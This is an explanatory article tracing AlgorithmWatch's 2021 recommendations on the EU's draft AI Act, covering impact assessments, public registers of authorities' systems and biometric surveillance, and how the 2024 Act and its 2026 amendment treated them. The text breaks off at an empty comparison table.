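# AlgorithmWatch's 2021 feedback on the EU's proposed AI Act, and what became of its demands

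## What did AlgorithmWatch tell the Commission in August 2021?

In August 2021, AlgorithmWatch sent the European Commission eight recommendations on the draft Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Three of them went well beyond the draft: an impact assessment for every automated decision system, a public list of all such systems that authorities use, and effective legal remedies for the people whom the decisions affect. The Commission had proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 and invited public comments that summer. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, before its main duties had started to apply.

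AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, with a Swiss branch. It studies automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make or support decisions about people. In an earlier paper for the Commission, AlgorithmWatch (2020) described an ADM system as a chain of steps. People design a way to gather data, collect the data, develop algorithms to analyse them, and define a model for interpreting the results. The system then acts on that interpretation. On this view, an ADM system can be based on a simple points table or a neural network, and it includes the office that uses the software as well as the code. AlgorithmWatch gave the example of facial recognition, arguing that it would be unacceptable for a government to watch whole populations with such a system even if it could identify every citizen correctly, which AlgorithmWatch thought very unlikely.

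### The draft and the consultation

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) divided uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It banned a handful of practices as unacceptable and left minimal-risk systems almost unregulated. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, it mainly required that people know they are dealing with a machine. Nearly all the detailed duties applied to high-risk systems. A system could count as high-risk because it was part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use appeared in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas that included employment, education, public benefits, policing and migration.

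Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the draft with four decades of EU product-safety law. The comparison explains much of what AlgorithmWatch disliked. In product-safety law, the legislature sets general requirements, private standards bodies turn them into technical specifications, and the manufacturer checks its own product before selling it anywhere in the Union. The Commission applied the same scheme to software. The provider, meaning the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market, had to check that the system met the technical requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. The company or authority that used the system in its own work, called the "user" in the draft and the "deployer" in the final Act, had much less to do. This scheme suits a product like a toaster, which does roughly the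 same thing wherever it is used, but what software for ranking job applicants or benefit claims does depends far more on who uses it and for what.

The Commission collected comments through "Have your say", its public consultation website. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, gave the closing date as 6 August 2021 in *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act*. *European Commission Outlines Proposed Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Kirk, Righini and colleagues at a law firm (2021), reports 304 pieces of feedback. The trade publication Tech Monitor gave the same number and called it far more than other technology bills had drawn.

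By then the Commission had already published its bill, and the time to influence its own choices had been 2020. According to Mondaq's *EU's Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the Commission planned to summarise the replies and pass them to Parliament and the Council for the legislative debate. AlgorithmWatch therefore addressed its requests to those two institutions, which could still amend the text.

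### Three of the demands dated from 2020

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a policy document that set out options for regulating AI, and asked for comments. *AI Regulation in the European Union*, a 2023 paper by political scientists, counted 1,216 contributions. It excluded 460 that did not identify the kind of respondent, and classed about 40 per cent of the rest as coming from companies and business associations.

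In its reply of June 2020, AlgorithmWatch made four main recommendations: public registers of ADM systems in the public sector, stronger remedies for people who contest a decision, independent national centres of expertise, and binding rules giving researchers, journalists and civil society organisations access to data. It put the registers first, arguing that every other effort fails if nobody knows a system is in use. Authorities would have had to disclose each system's purpose, its developer, the logic of its model and the results of any impact assessment. Private companies would have had to disclose the same information only where a system significantly affected a person, a group or society.

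The 2020 reply also contained AlgorithmWatch's first objection to the risk-based approach. The White Paper would have treated an application as high-risk only if it belonged to a listed sector. AlgorithmWatch said that VioGén, which Spanish police use to forecast gender-based violence, and Ghostwriter, a program for detecting exam fraud, would probably not count as high-risk under that rule. It proposed judging systems instead by how far they affect people's life chances, how many people they reach, and whether their decisions rest on mere correlation.

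When AlgorithmWatch answered the second consultation in August 2021, it had already been calling for the register, the remedies and research access for more than a year. Its demand for a universal impact assessment was newer. In 2020 it had mentioned such assessments mostly to say that their results belonged in the register, and had not made them one of its four main recommendations. The national centres of expertise, however, do not appear in the published summary of the 2021 submission.

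### The eight recommendations

That summary, AlgorithmWatch's *Draft AI Act*, welcomed the proposal as a start and then went through its weaknesses in order. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch explained some of the reasoning more fully in September 2022, in written evidence to the German parliament's digital affairs committee. That evidence, *Sachverständigenstellungnahme* (an expert statement) (Müller 2022), drew expressly on the 2021 submission and on a joint statement signed by more than 120 organisations.

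**Scope.** AlgorithmWatch first recommended that the law apply according to a system's effect on individuals and society, whatever the technology. The draft instead defined AI by a list of techniques: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical methods including search and optimisation. AlgorithmWatch called the resulting scope broad but porous, and proposed "automated or algorithmic decision-making systems" as a better concept. The Commission meant its definition to be "technology-neutral", according to *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing from Parliament's research service. The definition nevertheless depended on a list of techniques, though a long one.

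AlgorithmWatch made two requests about the risk-based approach. One was that member states keep the right to impose additional requirements. An EU law that harmonises a market normally stops governments from adding their own rules for the same products, to prevent a patchwork. If the Act imposes almost no requirements on a system at the lowest risk level, that system may end up with less scrutiny than under national law. AlgorithmWatch called this potential effect of the approach self-defeating. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the same concern about legitimate national policy on AI.

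AlgorithmWatch's other request was a mandatory impact assessment for *every* system that a public or private actor deploys. The assessment would examine each system in its particular setting and determine its risk level case by case. The Commission's draft instead started from a list of uses and attached duties to those on the list.

Müller later gave the main argument for this. Discriminatory results do not always come from skewed training data, so a provider cannot prevent them all by cleaning up its data. They may come from the purpose the system is used for, or from inequalities in the place where it is used, and only an assessment by the deployer can account for these. By then, though, Müller was asking for a fundamental rights assessment before and during each new deployment "at least" for high-risk systems. That was already a retreat from the 2021 position, and a sensible one if the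 aim was to get something into the law. Taken literally, the original demand covered a program that sorts a town hall's incoming post as well as one that flags families for a fraud investigation.

**Standards and conformity assessment.** The third recommendation was to make risk assessment "more than a fig leaf". AlgorithmWatch asked for standards bodies to follow open and democratic procedures that included civil society, and for a conformity assessment that providers could not evade, with third-party oversight. Under the draft, providers of almost all the systems in Annex III could assess their own systems. Only remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) required assessment by an outside body. Müller pointed out that many providers are companies with a strong interest in getting their product to market. She also described standard-setting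 as opaque, open to industry lobbying and short of expertise in fundamental rights. How standards are set matters because a technical standard for acceptable error rates in a recruitment tool, for example, also determines how many people may wrongly lose a chance at a job.

The draft provided for a public EU database in which providers would register their high-risk systems. This would show which systems were on the market, but not which police forces or welfare offices had bought them. AlgorithmWatch asked the Commission to supplement the database with a list of all ADM systems used by public authorities, regardless of risk level. It did not ask for private companies to list all of theirs. Each entry for a public authority's system would include its purpose, an explanation of its model, who developed and deployed it, and the results of any impact assessment.

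Müller explained why authorities should face stricter rules. People can switch banks, at least in principle, but they have no alternative to the immigration office. Authorities also hold sensitive data about people and have a direct duty to protect their rights. In her 2022 statement, Müller went further than the summary and wanted private deployers to register their uses of high-risk systems too.

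**Enforcement.** In its fifth point, AlgorithmWatch asked for clearer roles for the national authorities, private testing bodies and new European board that would share supervision under the draft. It also wanted supervisors to be independent, to have enough money and staff, and to understand both technology and fundamental rights. An inspectorate used to checking products for electrical faults may know very little about discrimination law.

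AlgorithmWatch's sixth recommendation combined two demands from 2020. It called for a legal right to access data for public-interest research, within the limits of data protection law, and for affordable, easy-to-use remedies that would let individuals and groups contest automated decisions. The draft gave affected people no individual rights and no procedure for triggering an investigation.

Müller argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, only partly filled that gap. Its rule on automated decisions does not protect people where software supports a human decision-maker, and she expected a human to be involved in most high-risk cases. Data protection law also does not cover every system that works without personal data, such as one that makes predictions about places or groups.

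**Biometric surveillance.** AlgorithmWatch asked for a complete ban on biometric recognition in public space wherever it can lead to mass surveillance. The Commission had proposed banning only real-time use by police, with exceptions. The ban would not have stopped a shop from scanning its customers' faces, or police from searching last week's recordings. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch had already regretted that the Commission dropped the idea of a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places, perhaps for three to five years, from a draft of its White Paper.

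**Workers.** The last recommendation would have given employees a right to know the purpose of a system used at work and how it is supposed to achieve that purpose. AlgorithmWatch also wanted procedures for participation and co-determination, in which staff representatives have a say in certain management decisions, as they do through German works councils. It warned that workers would otherwise become mere objects of a "governance by algorithm".

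Several of these proposals depended on each other. The impact assessment would supply information for the database, and people and researchers would learn from the database that a system existed. Müller noted that people affected by an AI system often do not know it, so a right to contest the resulting decisions is of little use to them.

### Who agreed and who did not

Other digital rights groups shared many of these positions. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups, replied on 3 August, calling the proposal a globally significant step but doubting how far it protected fundamental rights (EDRi, 2021). According to Tech Monitor, EDRi wanted to ban remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for any purpose, as well as predictive systems in policing and some uses in migration control. It thus relied more on bans than AlgorithmWatch did. Access Now, an international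 digital rights organisation, was closer to AlgorithmWatch on procedure. Its *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised the lack of obligations on users of AI systems and called for a wider EU database, alongside additional prohibitions. Access Now and AlgorithmWatch had jointly proposed public-sector registers in 2020, which helps explain the similarity.

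Industry associations also disliked the definition of AI, but their objection was that it was too broad. Seven national AI associations, from Germany, France, Austria, Bulgaria, Poland, Slovenia and Croatia, complained in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that it would cover almost any software. The British association techUK objected that it seemed to cover statistical software and even general computer programs, and Huawei and IBM also asked for a narrower definition. TechUK wanted the high-risk label only for systems with a high probability of harming someone.

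Both camps thought the Commission had set the law's scope badly, but their remedies were incompatible. A narrower list of techniques would have exempted the simple scoring software that AlgorithmWatch wanted the law to cover. The companies' concern about workload was fair, and AlgorithmWatch's plan made it more pressing. If impact decides what the law covers, someone has to examine each system to find out whether the law applies. AlgorithmWatch accepted that extra work for every system. The expense could be considerable for a small software firm. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Tech Monitor that even the official estimate of about €7,000 for a conformity assessment left out staff time and consultants.

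The alliance and AlgorithmWatch took similar positions on standards. The alliance complained that small companies have very little representation in the standards bodies and no time for their committees, so large companies would probably shape the rules.

### What happened to the definition and the biometric ban

The legislators dropped the list of techniques but did not replace it with a test of impact. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, even if those rules greatly affect others. The amendment of July 2026 left the definition unchanged.

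AlgorithmWatch did not get its full ban on biometric mass surveillance. The Act prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing persons, averting an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects of listed serious crimes. Parliament voted in 2023 for a real-time ban without these exceptions, but gave it up in negotiations with the Council. The Act classifies identification from recorded footage as high-risk and allows police to use it under conditions.

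### The calendar

European Sources Online records the steps up to the Act's publication. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, covers the later amendment.

- **6 December 2022:** the Council adopted its position on the draft.
- **14 June 2023:** Parliament adopted its negotiating position.
- **9 December 2023:** the two institutions reached a political deal.
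- **13 March and 21 May 2024:** Parliament and then the Council approved the text. It appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August.
- **November 2025:** the Commission proposed to amend the Act as part of a package to simplify digital law.
- **8 July 2026:** Parliament and the Council adopted that amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July.

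The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, most of which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use in an Annex III area, such as a new recruitment tool or a new system that a welfare office uses to decide on benefits. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators justified the delay by citing late technical standards and member states that had not set up their authorities in time.

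A high-risk system already on the market or in service when the rules begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Article 111 of the AI Act already contained this deadline before the Omnibus amendment.

The legislators explained in 2026 that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that first came onto the market in 2027, before the December deadline, and the exemption would still cover it. A public authority that bought the same tool would have until August 2030 to comply.

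## Must anyone assess the effects on people before an AI system is used?

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The duty takes effect for new systems in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. An ordinary company that buys software to rank job applicants has no such duty, and neither does a public office whose software falls outside the high-risk category. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch asked for an assessment in all of these cases.

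### The argument over fixed lists

AlgorithmWatch called the risk-based approach potentially self-defeating, partly because a list drawn up in advance cannot take account of how people will use a system. In its April 2022 list of demands to the legislators, it argued that the level of risk also depends on context, so nobody can fully determine it beforehand. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, gives the example of AI-powered video surveillance. The same cameras affect different people and different rights on a high-crime street, inside a school and at a national border.

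Harmonisation may prevent a national parliament from requiring an assessment for harmful software that the list leaves out, so a mistake in the list is harder to correct. The final Act does let governments adopt rules more favourable to workers and stricter rules on biometric identification in public spaces, as the updated version of AlgorithmWatch's *A guide to the AI Act, the EU’s new AI rulebook* (2022) notes. AlgorithmWatch had wanted governments to have that freedom for ADM systems in general.

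The case for a risk-based law is that regulators and companies have limited time. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) argues that duties should be proportionate to the harm a system can do, so that supervisors can concentrate on the most dangerous products. Ebers also wants lawmakers to weigh a system's benefits, including those society loses by not using it. The paper acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association.

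Ebers nevertheless dislikes the closed list almost as much as AlgorithmWatch does. Both complain that the Act does not classify systems case by case. A tool for finding duplicates in a dataset can count as high-risk under Annex III merely because someone uses it in a sensitive area, while a robot that talks to elderly people in care is not covered by the high-risk rules unless it qualifies as a medical device. Ebers wants the Commission to use better evidence to refine the categories through guidelines and amendments, whereas AlgorithmWatch wanted whoever uses a system to assess it.

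Proportionality is a good argument against assessing every private system, because staff who are busy assessing a mail-sorting program have less time to assess a fraud model. The argument is weaker against a duty limited to public authorities. Canada already has a similar duty under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Ebers cites. The directive requires public bodies to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, and it covers any tool or statistical model that recommends or makes an administrative decision about a client.

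Ebers has a more basic objection: risk assessment does not suit fundamental rights at all. On this view, an activity is either lawful or unlawful, and a FRIA wrongly implies that violations can be measured by degrees. Mantelero accepts the danger but thinks a properly conducted FRIA avoids it. The deployer may not use the system's economic benefits to justify a high risk to someone's rights. It may restrict a right only where necessary and proportionate to protect a competing interest, the test courts already apply.

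### How the demand shrank

By April 2022 AlgorithmWatch no longer demanded an assessment for every AI system. It asked for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from anyone about to use a high-risk system, and from public authorities for every AI system they deployed, whatever its risk level. A town hall would still have had to assess its mail sorter, if the sorter counted as AI, but private companies would not have had to assess their lower-risk systems. For companies, AlgorithmWatch thus accepted that the duty would depend on the Act's list of high-risk systems, and it asked for ways to keep that list up to date.

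The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require deployers to assess an AI system's effects on people before using it. Providers had to look for foreseeable risks in their own products, but no one had to examine how a particular office or company would use those products.

Parliament added the duty as Article 29a of its negotiating position, which it adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Union's summary of the vote. Article 29a applied to public and private deployers of all high-risk systems in Annex III, except those for managing critical infrastructure such as power grids. Parliament thus took up the part of AlgorithmWatch's 2022 demand that concerned high-risk systems, but not its call for an assessment of every AI system a public authority uses.

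Deployers would also have had to notify the supervisory authority and, as far as possible, involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, such as equality bodies and consumer agencies. These bodies would have had six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized companies could have skipped this step. Mantelero considers even this a rather limited form of participation.

### What survived the negotiations

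Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the final text in closed negotiations known as trilogues. *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (Waem and Demircan, 2023) described the talks as they stood that November. The Council and other critics feared that the extra work of an assessment would scare companies away from using AI in Europe. The Council offered three versions of the assessment, all limited to public authorities, arguing that a forthcoming directive on corporate due diligence would impose similar duties on private companies. Waem and Demircan, both commercial lawyers, thought the assessment's aim legitimate but doubted that many organisations had the skills to judge a complex system against each fundamental right.

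Others argued that the FRIA was unnecessary because the GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Mantelero replies that in practice these assessments give minimal attention to any right other than data protection.

The compromise was closer to the Council's position than to Parliament's. The text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, as adopted in 2024, covers two groups of deployers:

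- Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess any high-risk system in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of such services.
- Any deployer, public or private, must assess a system that evaluates people's creditworthiness, or that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are outside the credit category.

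The legislators also shortened the list of contents. The letters in the right-hand column are those of Article 27.

| Subject | Parliament's Article 29a (2023) | Article 27 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the system | Its purpose, and where and for how long the deployer will use it | (a) The deployer's processes in which it will use the system; (b) the period and frequency of use |
| People | Categories of people and groups likely to be affected | (c) The same, in the specific context |
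| Harm | Foreseeable impact on fundamental rights; specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable people; harm to the environment | (d) Specific risks of harm to the people in (c), taking account of the provider's information |
| Legality | Verification that the use complies with EU and national law on fundamental rights | No separate item |
| Human oversight | Part of the deployer's governance system | (e) How the deployer will implement it, following the instructions for use |
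| Response | A detailed plan to mitigate the harms; complaint handling and redress | (f) Measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms |

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but it must update the information when circumstances change. After the assessment, the deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not have to wait for approval.

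Deployers can be exempted from notification in an emergency, when a market surveillance authority allows a system into use before its conformity assessment is complete. The Commission's draft permitted such early use for reasons ranging from public security and the protection of life and health to the protection of key industrial assets. An exempted deployer must still assess the system's effects on people.

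### A benefits agency looks for fraud

AlgorithmWatch used the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as its main example of what can go wrong. In its account, an algorithmic system created risk profiles of families using indicators such as dual nationality and low income. The authorities then demanded money back from people the system had singled out, without having evidence of any crime. Tens of thousands of families fell into poverty, and over a thousand children went into foster care.

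Suppose a benefits agency planned to introduce a similar system, one that learns from past cases and helps to decide whose benefits to reclaim. The 2021 proposal would have classed it as high-risk, because Annex III included public benefits, and its provider would have had to check the data and the accuracy of the scores. But much of the damage in the Dutch case came after the scoring, when officials treated a high score as grounds for demanding money. The proposal would not have required the agency to examine that practice in advance.

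The 2022 version of AlgorithmWatch's demand would have required the agency to check before launch whether its use of the system met human rights standards, and scoring people by dual nationality would have been hard to defend. The original 2021 demand also covered a fraud score that officials had worked out using hand-written rules, which the final Act does not treat as AI.

Under Article 27, the agency has to write an assessment because it is a public body. The exception for fraud detection applies to the credit category, so it does not exempt the agency. The agency would describe how a score leads to an investigation or a repayment demand, and how long and how often it will use the system. It would have to list low-income families and people with a second nationality among those likely to be affected, and a false accusation followed by a debt they cannot pay among the risks. It would then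 explain which officials review the scores and what it will do if accusations are wrong, such as suspending collection and reopening the cases. An honest assessment would have described the Dutch disaster fairly well. The agency could then send the assessment to the authority and start using the system.

A coalition of rights groups, with two AlgorithmWatch staff among the contributors, criticised that last step in Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Deployers have to list risks, but Article 27 does not explicitly require them to judge whether those risks are acceptable under fundamental rights law, or to prevent them where possible. They only have to say what they will do once a risk has materialised, by which time someone has probably been harmed. The coalition also regretted that, at a late stage, negotiators had removed the duty to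 consult affected people and civil society, so in the benefits example nobody has to consult any claimants.

Mantelero reads the law more generously, arguing that a public authority must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and its national constitution in any case, so it cannot identify a violation and carry on. Mantelero thinks leaving out the mitigation plan was a mistaken attempt to reduce the burden on deployers and only made the Act harder to comply with. The legal argument is persuasive, but the coalition's criticism is about the form, and in practice an agency under pressure to recover money is more likely to do what a form requires than to work out what the Charter implies.

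### Did advocacy win the assessment?

After Parliament's vote, *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023), by coalition member ECNL, called the result a success of civil society. When the political deal came in December 2023, AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal* attributed the mandatory assessment to "the intense advocacy efforts of civil society organizations". In its 2024 analysis, the coalition said it had convinced the EU institutions of the need for fundamental rights impact assessments.

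The Commission's draft did not require deployers to assess an AI system's effects on people before using it. AlgorithmWatch and its partners publicly asked for such a requirement, and Parliament then wrote one much like it. This sequence is consistent with the campaign having influenced Parliament, but Parliament might have written the requirement anyway. Companies had been carrying out human rights impact assessments for years, and the GDPR offered a model for making them compulsory.

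*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2024) used process tracing, which reconstructs step by step how a decision came about, to find out which institution strengthened or weakened the protection of fundamental rights. The trilogues were pivotal, and Parliament succeeded in adding safeguards. But the Council had the most influence on policing, migration and national security, because member states were reluctant to give up authority in those areas. Palmiotto's summary of these findings, which preceded the journal version (Palmiotto, 2025), attributes the outcome to what the institutions wanted and does not mention advocacy groups.

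This does not refute AlgorithmWatch, since advocacy may be one reason Parliament wanted what it did. But it suggests that any such influence ended once the text left Parliament. EDRi's *Packed with loopholes* complains that rights groups had little opportunity for input in the Council and during the trilogues, and the trilogue negotiators exempted most private companies from the duty. Advocacy probably helped to get the FRIA into Parliament's text, and Parliament's negotiators then kept part of it in the law. It is impossible to say how much of this is due to AlgorithmWatch in particular, because it campaigned alongside more than 120 other organisations.

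### Providers still check their own systems

AlgorithmWatch had less success with third-party oversight. For most of Annex III, including employment, education and public benefits, the final Act lets providers do the conformity assessment themselves. The draft made an exception for biometric systems, which an outside body had to check unless the provider fully applied the official technical standards and chose to do the check itself. The Act kept that option.

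Parliament did not seriously challenge this arrangement. Its amendments would have required an outside body to check a biometric system if the provider thought this was necessary, which is a weak safeguard when the provider is in a hurry. The Commission may later extend outside checks to other areas of Annex III.

AlgorithmWatch got part of what it asked for on standards. Under Article 40 of the Act, those who write the standards must seek a balanced representation of interests and the effective participation of all stakeholders. If the standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights, the Commission can adopt its own specifications. But standards bodies still write the standards, and according to Mantelero, the Commission has acknowledged that these bodies lack expertise in fundamental rights. Mantelero would have kept effects on rights out of the technical standards altogether,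 because these effects vary with the technology, the place and the people concerned. Providers and deployers would instead assess them using official guidance.

The provider also makes the initial decision on whether its system is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. The provider documents its decision and registers the system, but a market surveillance authority can later overrule the decision. A system that profiles individuals cannot use the exemption, so the fraud score would remain high-risk.

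A program that summarises claimants' files for a caseworker might well qualify as preparatory, even though a misleading summary could lead to someone losing a benefit. The agency then wouldn't have to write a FRIA, because Article 27 applies only to high-risk systems. So a software company's view of its own product can determine whether a public authority has to assess the effects on claimants.

AlgorithmWatch blames the exemption on heavy lobbying by industry, but Parliament had some part in it too. Its own text contained a version of the exemption, which Access Now's *Big wins, but gaps remain* criticised after the committee vote that preceded the June 2023 plenary. Ebers focuses instead on the burden on providers of harmless tools. These tools still fall under Annex III at first, and their providers have to prove and document that they do not belong there.

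### The Omnibus and the missing template

The Digital Omnibus of 2026 kept the FRIA, despite pressure from industry to remove or replace it. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position that AlgorithmWatch also signed, welcomed this but raised concerns about a change to Article 27. The 2024 text already said that a FRIA should complement an existing data protection impact assessment. The change also lets deployers quote or cross-refer to the relevant parts of that assessment, if those parts meet the article's requirements.

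This is reasonable where the two assessments overlap, since there is little point in describing the same group of claimants twice. The signatories feared that some deployers would declare that their data protection assessment covered everything and never carry out a FRIA. In their experience, most data protection assessments concentrate on data security. Storing scores securely would not stop a benefits agency from using them to demand money from innocent families.

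Article 27 requires the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to develop a template questionnaire, with an automated tool, to simplify compliance. Deployers must submit the completed form when they notify the authority. Mantelero warned in 2024 that the template could reduce the assessment to filling in a questionnaire. In June 2026 EDRi and its co-signatories still described the template as forthcoming, and were counting on it to clarify how the two assessments fit together.

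## Can the public find out which AI systems authorities use?

From December 2027, public authorities that introduce a new high-risk AI system must register its use in an EU database that anyone can search. Police, migration and border authorities will register most of their systems in a section closed to the public, and no authority has to register a system outside the high-risk category. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch asked for a public list of every automated decision system that authorities use.

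### The database in the 2021 draft

Article 51 of the Commission's draft required providers to register a high-risk system in an Annex III area before selling it or putting it into service. Under Article 60, the Commission would run the database of registered systems and keep it open to the public. Annex VIII listed what providers had to enter: contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, whether it was still on the market and in which member states, any certificate from an outside testing body, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Providers of police and migration systems did not have to publish the instructions. EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) pointed out this exception.

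Someone who suspected a benefits office of scoring claimants could have learned from this database that a company sold scoring software in their country, but nobody had to record which offices had bought it.

AlgorithmWatch's proposed list of all systems used by authorities would have filled this gap for the public sector. Müller later argued that the Act's other checks were weak because providers and users mostly assess themselves, and that a public database would let academics, journalists and campaigners do some of the checking. Researchers also need to know where a system is in use before they can study its effects. For example, they cannot compare how welfare algorithms treat single parents in different cities without knowing which cities use them.

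Müller wanted the stricter rules for authorities to also cover systems that others use on their behalf. She warned that arrangements such as public-private partnerships can blur the line between public and private bodies, and that this must not become a loophole.

### The amendments of April 2023

While Parliament was finishing its position, AlgorithmWatch drafted the demand as legal text and extended it to private companies. It published the text as *Ensure consistent and meaningful public transparency* (2023), with support from Access Now, EDRi, the European Disability Forum and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

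Under the amended Article 51, providers would still have had to register their high-risk systems, along with certain lower-risk ones, such as those that sort people by biometric features or that evaluate people and influence their access to goods and services. Any company or public body would have had to register its use of one of these systems before starting. Public authorities would have had to do so for every AI system, whatever its risk.

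Each use needed its own entry. A city that used the same scoring program for housing benefit and childcare subsidies would have had to make two entries, since the program could harm different people in each case.

The amended Article 60 would have put providers' and users' entries into one database that was free to use, machine-readable and accessible to people with disabilities. The Commission would have had to give authorities technical and administrative help with their entries.

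Most of the new detail was in Annex VIII. The user of a high-risk system would have stated what it used the system for, in what context, where and for how long. It would have explained the system's general logic, its design assumptions and what it was meant to optimise, said who was likely to be affected, and published the results of its impact assessment. If data protection prevented full publication, the supervisory authority would have received the results and the public entry would have mentioned this.

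Authorities would have given much the same information about their other AI systems. They would have published the results of an impact assessment only if they had done one, but they would also have had to estimate each system's environmental effects over its whole life. AlgorithmWatch added to Recital 69 that authorities should ask providers for the technical explanations, which a local authority would struggle to write itself.

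This is roughly what a claimant's lawyer would want to know about a fraud model, but it is far too much detail for a program that sorts a town hall's post. An authority that had to write two hundred such entries would probably write them badly, and the few important ones would be harder to find.

### Germany proposed a shorter entry

The German government had already suggested a simpler scheme in comments that the European Union's Council secretariat circulated on 19 September 2022. Authorities would have to register every AI system before using it, in a separate public database under a new Article 60a. Each entry would need only the system's name, a brief description of its purpose, and the authority's name and contact details. The government was still considering whether to leave out systems that could not affect fundamental rights, and how to limit the costs.

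Germany's proposed list was the better design for low-risk systems. A citizen would have learned that a system existed and whom to ask about it, and an official could have completed the entry in a few minutes. An entry that short would have given too little information about a fraud model, but Germany intended the list to supplement the register of high-risk systems.

Müller welcomed the government's support and said it had joined AlgorithmWatch's position. In its comments, the German government justified stricter rules for public authorities in nearly the same words as AlgorithmWatch's paper of April 2023, referring to their "unique role and responsibility" and their primary obligation to protect fundamental rights. Comparing these two texts doesn't show who wrote the passage first, but AlgorithmWatch had already published detailed recommendations on the database by April 2022, so the government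 may well have borrowed it.

By December 2022 the German government had backtracked, according to AlgorithmWatch's *EU* (2022), an article on the Council's position. It had also pressed for looser requirements in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Sources in government and parliament told AlgorithmWatch that this demand came from the interior ministry.

### What Parliament and the Council accepted

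On 21 April 2022, Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, presented a draft report that would require public authorities to register their uses of high-risk systems. In *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, AlgorithmWatch counted this among its core demands, along with a database that was easy to navigate and machine-readable. It regretted that the draft left out private companies' uses, and authorities' uses of systems that were not high-risk.

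The Council's position of December 2022 also required authorities to register when they used a high-risk system. However, it exempted law enforcement, border control, immigration and asylum authorities, and providers did not have to register systems they made for these areas.

In June 2023 Parliament went slightly further on private companies. Its text, presented alongside the Council's in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), required public authorities and "gatekeepers", the very large online platforms that the EU's Digital Markets Act regulates, to register their uses. Other companies could do so voluntarily. Authorities would have had to describe the intended use, including the area and period it covered.

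Neither institution adopted the demand for a list of all systems. Both wanted at least some authorities to register high-risk uses, so that part of the demand was fairly likely to survive the trilogues, and it is now Article 49(3) of the Act. According to Recital 131, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, authorities should register themselves before using a listed high-risk system and then select the system from the providers' entries. They may not use a system that its provider has not registered.

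Article 71 makes the database public, except for its restricted parts, and requires it to be easy to navigate and machine-readable. Under Annex VIII, a provider must now add a short description of the data its system uses and the system's operating logic, which the 2021 draft did not require. The authority enters its own name and contact details, a link to the provider's entry, a summary of the findings of its fundamental rights impact assessment and, where applicable, a summary of its data protection impact assessment.

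The final Act left out the description of the authority's own use that Parliament had proposed. A provider might describe its product as a tool for "detecting irregularities in benefit claims". The public will find out whether the agency applies it to all claimants or only to new ones, and whether a high score stops payments, only if the agency includes this in one of the summaries.

### What a citizen could look up

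The answer differs sharply between four kinds of system. The middle column is based on AlgorithmWatch's text of April 2023, and the right-hand column is based on the Act once its high-risk rules apply.

| System | AlgorithmWatch's amendments | The Act |
|---|---|---|
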